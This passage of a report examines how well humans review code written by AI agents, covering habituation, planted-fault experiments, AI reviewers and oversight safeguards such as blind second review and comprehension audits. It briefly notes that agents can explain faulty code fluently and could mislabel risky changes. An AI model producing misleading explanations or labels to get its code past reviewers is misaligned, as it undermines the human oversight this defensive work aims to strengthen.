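Reviewers who had begun to skim might have written vaguer comments. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for this in 10,104 inline comments. They used the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, so the rise in approvals they report is not independent confirmation.

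As reviewers gained experience, their comments did not become significantly less varied in vocabulary or more predictable in wording. There was also no significant decline in how often comments referred to specific pieces of code, or in how often they contained a question or a call for action. The average comment was about the same length at the end (17.5 words) as at the start (17.6). Reviewers wrote fewer words per review only because they wrote fewer comments.

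This makes a general decline in care somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out. Reviewers comment only on problems they notice, so they could describe those as precisely as ever while missing more of the others.

Yu, Liu and Zhang compared each reviewer's early and late comments using software that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. The comments differed by more than chance would produce, but reviewers changed in different directions. One person may have become more terse while another moved to a different part of the code. The paper's "habituation classifier" is a program for telling early comments from late ones, and a late comment isn't necessarily a careless one. The program did only slightly better than guessing "late" every time, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.71 on a standard measure of accuracy.

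### Conflicting trends in other records

Other records of code review give mixed evidence on whether people are paying less attention. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14 percent, the same as for human-written code. Project teams seem to have often merged agents' work without review at first, then started to review it as they do human-written code.

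Agarwal and colleagues' finding contrasts with the habituation that Yu and colleagues describe, but the two studies measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues counted whether pull requests were reviewed at all, while Yu and colleagues examined what reviewers decided. More pull requests could be getting a review while each review becomes less thorough. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their results depend on definitions. Agents' code gets either more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether the programmer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

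*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submits. Human comments per thousand lines of code have declined, which suggests that reviewers give each line less attention. This decline would also be expected if the same people received far more lines to review.

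Comparisons made at a single point in time also conflict. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports less discussion of agents' pull requests than of human ones. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), the pull requests of four out of five agents attracted more comments than human ones, although projects merged them faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that a person wrote with an AI system closed without explicit review. Contributors with little standing in a project got such work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did. Such light review may be a serious weakness in those projects, but it is a low level of checking rather than a decline over time.

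### Planted faults in AI-written code

An experiment can avoid the main difficulty with these records, because the researchers know where the faults are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent fault that the checks missed. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

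In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example would not reveal the error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance instead of zero.

Participants improved during the session, finding and fixing 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round (28 percent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 percent). Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions performed, and one participant said that this made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice may have helped too. Reviewers at work may still become less careful over time, since few of them get a report on what they missed.

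In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a fault, they had done at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but in 23 of these it was a general one, such as asking the agent whether its code was right. In five cases, a participant produced a result that exposed the fault and didn't recognise it. Of the 43 cases with a confidence rating where participants missed or failed to fix the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34. A reviewer's confidence in the code is therefore a poor guide to whether it is sound. Reviewers' sense of how thoroughly they have checked may be more useful, at least compared with their own usual standard. Participants rated their checking as more thorough on tasks where they spent longer than was normal for them. Their average rating for thoroughness was 4.1 out of 5 when they caught the silent fault and 3.5 when they missed it.

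The experiment also tested habituation on a small scale. If harmless results make people careless, a visible failure should make them careful again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults (50 percent) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure restored attention only briefly. But participants fixed about 39 percent of the silent faults that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the effect had worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level instead of falling to 9 percent. The 9 percent figure comes from only six people, so chance explains it at least as well.

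The tasks were short, and most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers. The advanced ones fixed 57 percent of the silent faults and the beginners 17 percent. Success rates varied even more between faults, from 8 to 75 percent, so the overall rate is weak evidence of what professional reviewers would catch.

### A few hours or several months?

A vigilance decrement develops during a single spell of work, and Mackworth's observers recovered from it in half an hour. Some of the 400 reviewers spread their reviews over almost six months, with many nights of sleep in between. The rise in approvals over those months must therefore come from something that lasts, such as habituation, trust, better code or a permanently longer queue, and not from an accumulating vigilance decrement.

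Practitioners describe another process that could make review less careful over months. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 articles and online discussions, used an AI model to label a random sample of 3,100, and built a theory from the claims they contained, which still needs testing. According to many of these accounts, a heavy review load makes people skim. Reviewers who skim learn less about the code, so they are less able to judge the next change. This resembles the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in plant operators, and neither a rest nor a visible failure would quickly reverse it. Agarwal and colleagues treat the accounts as arguments rather than facts, since some come from companies selling review tools and AI systems may have written others.

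The same accounts also mention tiredness within a single day. One programmer wrote of reading AI-generated code for a few hours: "I'm more drained than I'd be after twice as long actually writing code." This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the programmer missed faults. The students in the vigilance experiments also found watching exhausting.

A decline in care within the day could contribute to the trend over months. If reviewers' queues grow, they may review for longer at a sitting, which would mean they do more of their reviews in later months while tired. Researchers could use the dates and times in the public records to compare the first review in a sitting with the tenth. The comparison would show only what reviewers approved, because the records don't identify which changes were faulty.

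No published experiment seems to have measured whether people miss a larger share of the faults in AI-written code the longer they spend reviewing. The nearest is *First Come First Served* (2022), which did not involve AI-written code. In it, 106 people reviewed a code change with two bugs in different files, and the order of the files varied. Participants were more likely to find a bug if its file came first. The effect was statistically significant for the bug that occurred only with unusual inputs.

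The reviewers' attention may have declined as they read, but they could also stop whenever they liked, so some may have skimmed or never reached the last file. The order of the files also doesn't show how many minutes a reviewer can work before she starts to miss more faults. To find that out, researchers would have to place the same faults at random points in a session of an hour or more, and record which files each reviewer opened and for how long. If a reviewer looked at a fault late in the session and missed it, that would point to a vigilance decrement, but if she never opened the file, it would mean she had stopped checking.

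## Which of these safeguards suit the review of AI-generated code?

Software teams have to choose safeguards without knowing how long a reviewer can read before she starts to miss more faults, but they can at least match each safeguard to the failure it addresses. A break may help a reviewer who has been reading for three hours, but it doesn't give her a reason to expect faults from an agent that is usually right, or shorten her queue.

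### Limits on time and on lines

The best-known limits on code review come from IBM in the 1970s, decades before AI-generated code. About four people met to inspect a program, and one explained its logic aloud while the others looked for errors. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan recommended two sessions a day of no more than two hours each, because teams tended to find fewer errors after two hours and recovered after doing something else. That sounds like a vigilance decrement, but he gave no figures with this advice, and a team talking through a program is very different from one person reading alone.

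Fagan suggested that each person read operating-system code at about 125 lines an hour in preparation and that the team inspect it at about 150. Programmers at the insurer Aetna went through a business application much faster, at 709 lines an hour in preparation and 539 in the meeting. Their inspections of the design and the code still found 82 percent of the errors discovered by the end of six months' use. Fagan cautioned that his data were illustrations and did not represent every situation.

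The usual modern limits on code review come from a study of Cisco by SmartBear, which sold the review software Cisco was using. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the results from 50 developers and 2,500 reviews, which SmartBear finished collecting in 2006. It recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It derives a one-hour limit on reviewing from these figures, because 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour, and gives no measurements of how reviewers' performance changed within a session.

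The evidence for the limit on lines is also weaker than it looks. SmartBear measured effectiveness by the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, which fell sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. This rate would fall even if reviewers found the same number of defects in every review. Three defects are 30 per 1,000 lines in a 100-line change but 5 per 1,000 in a 600-line change. Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line. According to the blog mikeconley.ca, which discusses the full study, the defect counts came from only 300 of the reviews because the logged data were unreliable, and reviewers sometimes spent very different amounts of time on the same code.

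These old speeds lead to very different review times for a modern change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical pull request had grown to 61 changed lines, which would take 29 minutes to read at Fagan's preparation speed for operating-system code but only 7 minutes at 500 lines an hour. In the newer Chromium OS study, longer reviews were more likely to catch a security defect. That supports taking longer, but the study doesn't give a maximum speed for reviewing code written by an agent.

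A one-hour limit is still a sensible default, because it is little trouble if the reviewer can stop and come back later. A team can also tell its agents to submit smaller changes, which are easier to read. However, splitting a feature into five pull requests can hide a fault that depends on how the parts fit together.

### Rotation and audits of approvals

An hour's break is unlikely to undo habituation built up over months. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of the agents' pull requests. They also suggest having a second person check long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers changes in their approval rates alongside data on later defects. They did not test any of these ideas.

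Rotation would help most if habituation fades while a reviewer does other work. If habituation depends only on how many agent-written changes she has ever reviewed, rotation just delays it. Moving her from one agent to another may not help, because reviewers in Yu's data who dealt with several agents became more approving of three of them by similar amounts. Rotation also brings in reviewers who know less about the code and may miss faults that the usual reviewer would recognise.

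A long run of approvals, like a rising approval rate, can mean either that the reviewer has become less careful or that the agent's code has improved. A reviewer who approves 37 percent of changes would approve any given ten in a row by chance about once in 20,000 times. If the agent improves until 90 percent of its changes deserve approval, a careful reviewer will approve any given ten in a row 35 percent of the time. An alarm fixed at ten consecutive approvals would then go off often.

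The audit is more useful if someone rereads the approved changes and counts the faults. In the earlier example, each reviewer approved 37 of 100 changes, but the careful one let through 9 faults and the careless one 17. A colleague who reread 20 of each reviewer's approved changes and caught every fault would find about 5 from the careful reviewer and 9 from the careless one. If the colleague caught only half the faults, the counts would be about 2 and 5, and the audit would need a larger sample to tell the reviewers apart.

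### Planted faults with feedback

Airports plant false weapons partly to keep screeners expecting real ones, and a team could do the same with code. The review tool would insert a known fault into a copy of an agent's change. If the reviewer reported the fault, the tool would confirm that it was planted and show her the original change. If she approved the copy, the tool would show her what she had missed and block the merge to keep the fault out of the product.

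The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support for this, because participants fixed more silent faults after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of the gain, though. Planted faults need to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. Faults the team has already found in the agent's work would be a good source.

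A team could also use planted faults to decide how long a review session should be. It would need about 170 planted faults in the first hour of its sessions and about 170 in the last hour to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 50 percent of faults caught to 35 percent. Ten reviewers who each received one planted fault a day would take about seven weeks to provide the data.

### A second reviewer who has not seen the first verdict

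A second human reviewer can catch problems the first one missed because of tiredness or almost any other reason, but doubles the reading time. Agarwal and colleagues found that the programmer who started the agent is often the only reviewer, so many teams would first have to ensure that one independent person reads the change.

To keep the second review independent, the tool would hide the first reviewer's comments and verdict until the second reviewer had submitted hers. The agent's description of the change could also influence both reviewers. In the Cisco study, programmers had added explanatory notes to their changes in about 15 percent of reviews, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. SmartBear looked at 300 such reviews and concluded that the programmers had found their own mistakes while writing the notes. An agent, however, can produce a fluent explanation of code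 that doesn't work, and a reviewer who reads it first may check only whether the code matches the explanation.

A person reviewing AI-generated code needs to see the original task. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a separate statement of what the code should do, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself. The same is true of a human reviewer, who has no reason to object to code that ignores refunds if she never learns that customers can receive them.

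Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested blind second reviews with AI reviewers on eight cases containing planted defects. One pass found 14 out of 24. Two passes found 22 if the second model could not see the first model's findings, and 18 if it could. None of these differences was statistically significant after Kwon allowed for the 24 results coming from only eight cases. The experiment is too small to show whether hiding the first model's findings helps.

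### Can an AI system be the second reviewer?

Some teams, such as those at the company in He's study, already use AI reviewers for most changes. An AI reviewer can read every change without getting tired, so it avoids the vigilance decrement and the review queue. Its value depends on how many faults it finds and whether it misses the same faults as the model that wrote the code.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working unaided. The models also reported bugs that did not exist more often than teams of people and models did.

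In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model other than the one that wrote the code makes a better reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each draft, without running it, and submitted a final version. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether the drafts and the final versions were correct.

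| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Correct before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 72% → 90% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 72% → 84% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91% → 83% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91% → 91% |

Codex fixed nearly two-thirds of its own wrong drafts, so it did not simply repeat its mistakes. But the reviewers could rewrite the whole program, and a second attempt at a hard problem sometimes succeeds by luck. The experiment had no group in which Codex tried again without reviewing its draft, so it is unclear how much the reviewing helped.

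Using the better model seems to have mattered more than using two different models. Claude working alone solved 91 percent of the problems at about 23 cents each, while Codex with Claude as reviewer solved 90 percent at about 44 cents each. Letting Codex rewrite Claude's code made the code worse. A team can avoid this by having the AI reviewer report problems instead of changing the code, but someone then has to check the reports.

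*Broken by Default* (2026) also found that when models were asked to look for security flaws in 89 pieces of their own code, they recognised 70 (79 percent) as flawed. Every piece had a proven security flaw, so a model that called all code insecure would have scored 100 percent. The instruction also gave the models a hint that an ordinary review might not.

Reviews by different models still find some of the same errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) had several models review 30 documents and pieces of code containing 150 planted errors. Of the errors that at least one of two reviews found, both found 52 percent when the same model did both reviews and 37 to 46 percent when different models did them. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7 percent.

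This supports using a different model, but the second model may have been better at finding errors. Song found no significant difference between the mixed pair and two reviews by the strongest outside model. Song also excluded one run because its results might not have been genuine model output, and could not verify the other reviews by the original model. More importantly, planted errors can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

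Using models from different companies to write and review code may not make their mistakes independent. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Errors were more closely correlated among the more accurate models. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, but if the same holds for code, agents and their AI reviewers could share more of their remaining mistakes as both improve.

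A better test would be to plant known defects in realistic pull requests and compare reviews by the model that wrote the code, related models and independent models. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes this because GitHub's public records don't identify the models or the defects. To test whether models share blind spots, researchers would also need to include mistakes that the writing model made on its own.

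An AI reviewer's comments can be more useful than its verdict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches that looked plausible but were wrong. With one setting, the small model Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, but 16 of those reviews had named the defect, which a programmer who saw only the approval would have missed.

Reading all of an AI reviewer's comments takes time, and many are unhelpful. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (2026) found that models often judge correct code to be wrong. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), programmers adopted 16.6 percent of the AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5 percent of the human reviewers'. The adoption rate doesn't measure accuracy, since programmers may have ignored some good AI suggestions, but it suggests that they read and reject many of the AI's comments.

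AI help doesn't necessarily save reviewers time either. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which people who started with an automated review took about as long as those who didn't, possibly because they had to check its comments. In a randomised trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who were shown AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised spent 5.5 percent longer looking at the changes. The extra time disappeared when Meta hid the fixes unless reviewers chose to open them.

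Hiding the AI review until the reviewer has written down her own concerns could also keep the human check independent. She would then open the AI's comments and look at anything new. If she reads them first, she may skip code that they don't mention, as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not announce. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for studies that compare human, AI and mixed review to show whether AI support makes people's reviews shallower.

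### Does the reviewer understand the change?

A person can approve a change without understanding what it does, and neither rest nor a second reviewer who doesn't understand it either would help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes an oral examination for companies that build advanced AI systems. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, study it, and question the people responsible at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. The team would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to produce the answers. At least one person would have to understand each important part.

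The audit can end in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team had made up the gap. This requirement gives the audit more force than a dashboard, but the proposal has not been tested in the real world, and its grading rules are, by its own account, immature.

The auditors can check only a sample. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. Each audit takes an expert time to prepare, so the method suits large pieces of work better than individual pull requests.

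The proposal also relies on the threat of an audit to make people check more carefully, citing research by Mosier and colleagues on accountability. That research only weakly supports this idea, because the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

A test that takes less effort would be to have the reviewer predict what the code will do before she runs it. In the refund example, she would write that a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, then try it. Some of Dissanayake's participants produced a result that exposed the fault but did not recognise it. A written prediction would make the discrepancy harder to overlook, though this needs testing too. Even a reviewer who can explain the design perfectly may still miss a wrong sign in one line.

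*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends qualification standards for users, based on a case study of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. A similar standard for code reviewers could establish that they know an agent's typical weaknesses, but not that they had understood a particular change.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence in code review |
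|---|---|---|---|
| Short sessions and small changes | Decline with time on task, skimming | More pull requests | Old studies that don't isolate time on task |
| Rotation | Habituation | Less knowledge of the code | Proposed, not tested |
| Audits of approvals | Habituation, leniency | Rereading approved changes | Proposed, not tested |
| Planted faults with feedback | Expecting too few faults | Time spent on false faults | Improvement in a small experiment, perhaps from practice |
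| Blind second review | One reviewer's misses | Twice the reading time | Inconclusive test with AI reviewers |
| AI reviewer | Misses by people, long queues | False alarms, over-reliance | Several experiments, with results that depend on the model |
| Comprehension audit | Approval without understanding | Experts' time | Proposed, not tested |

### A day with sixty changes

A reviewer might have four hours to review 60 changes. Six are high-risk because they affect payments, logins or the deletion of data. Reading one change carefully takes 30 minutes.

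If she divides her time equally, each change gets four minutes. She would then read a typical 61-line change at a rate of 915 lines an hour. AgileConnection suggests that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

She could instead read the six high-risk changes in full, which takes three hours. In the last hour, she could read two more, chosen at random from the other 54. Only automated tests would check the remaining 52. She could work in two sessions of two hours, as Fagan advised, or take a break after every two changes to follow SmartBear's one-hour limit.

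What she gains depends on how much she would catch in four minutes. Suppose 20 percent of all changes contain a fault that the automated tests miss, and she catches 60 percent of these faults with a careful reading but 20 percent with a quick one. Over ten days, she would catch:

| | In high-risk changes (12 faults) | In other changes (108 faults) |
|---|---|---|
| Four minutes for every change | 2.4 | 21.6 |
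| Six in full and two at random | 7.2 | 2.4 |

Selective reading catches three times as many high-risk faults as a quick reading, but far fewer faults overall. It catches 4.8 more high-risk faults but misses 19.2 others that a quick reading would catch, so it is worthwhile only if a high-risk fault does, on average, more than four times as much harm as one of the others. That is easy to believe for a payment system. If a quick reading catches less than 8 percent of faults, selective reading also catches more in total.

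The plan also relies on correct risk labels. The chance that a human will read a dangerous change labeled low-risk is less than 4 percent. The team should therefore set the labels by fixed rules, based for example on which files a change touches, instead of letting the agent that wrote the change decide.

The two random readings each day are too few to catch most individual faults, but they can reveal a general problem. Over 20 working days, the reviewer reads 40 ordinary changes. If 10 percent of them contain a serious fault and she catches half of these, she has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. The team would then know that the tests are letting serious faults through. The changes must be chosen at random, because a busy reviewer who picks for herself will tend to pick short, easy ones.

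An AI reviewer could read the other 52 changes for about $13 a day, based on Xiang's experiment, in which adding Claude's review cost about 25 cents per problem. Changes to a large code base would probably cost more. But if the AI reviewer raised concerns about ten changes, investigating each for half an hour would take five hours, more time than she spends reviewing in a day. The team would need to decide in advance which warnings justify holding a change back.

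### What does not carry over from the cockpit

Code reviewers can take rest breaks more easily than pilots because they can pause their work. A reviewer doesn't need a colleague to take over during the break, and she won't miss a fault that appears and vanishes while she is away. She may need a few minutes to recall what she was checking, so it is better to stop at the end of a change than in the middle of one. The team can also reverse many mistakes by removing a bad change after merging it. But removing the change can't undo a leak of customers' data, which is another reason to read high-risk changes first.

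Limits on pilots' duty hours work partly because an airline must delay the flight if it can't find a rested crew. No regulator limits how many changes can wait for a code reviewer or how many she can approve in a day. If her employer cut her reviewing time from four hours to two without shortening the queue, her average time per change would fall from, say, four minutes to two. Similarly, hospitals in the ROSTERS trial shortened residents' shifts while the number of patients per resident rose.

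Limits on reviewing time therefore work only if the team also limits the number of changes. Reading all 60 carefully would take 30 hours, or seven to eight people reviewing for four hours each. A team with only one reviewer could accept eight changes a day for human review and make the agents wait, much as an airline delays a flight.
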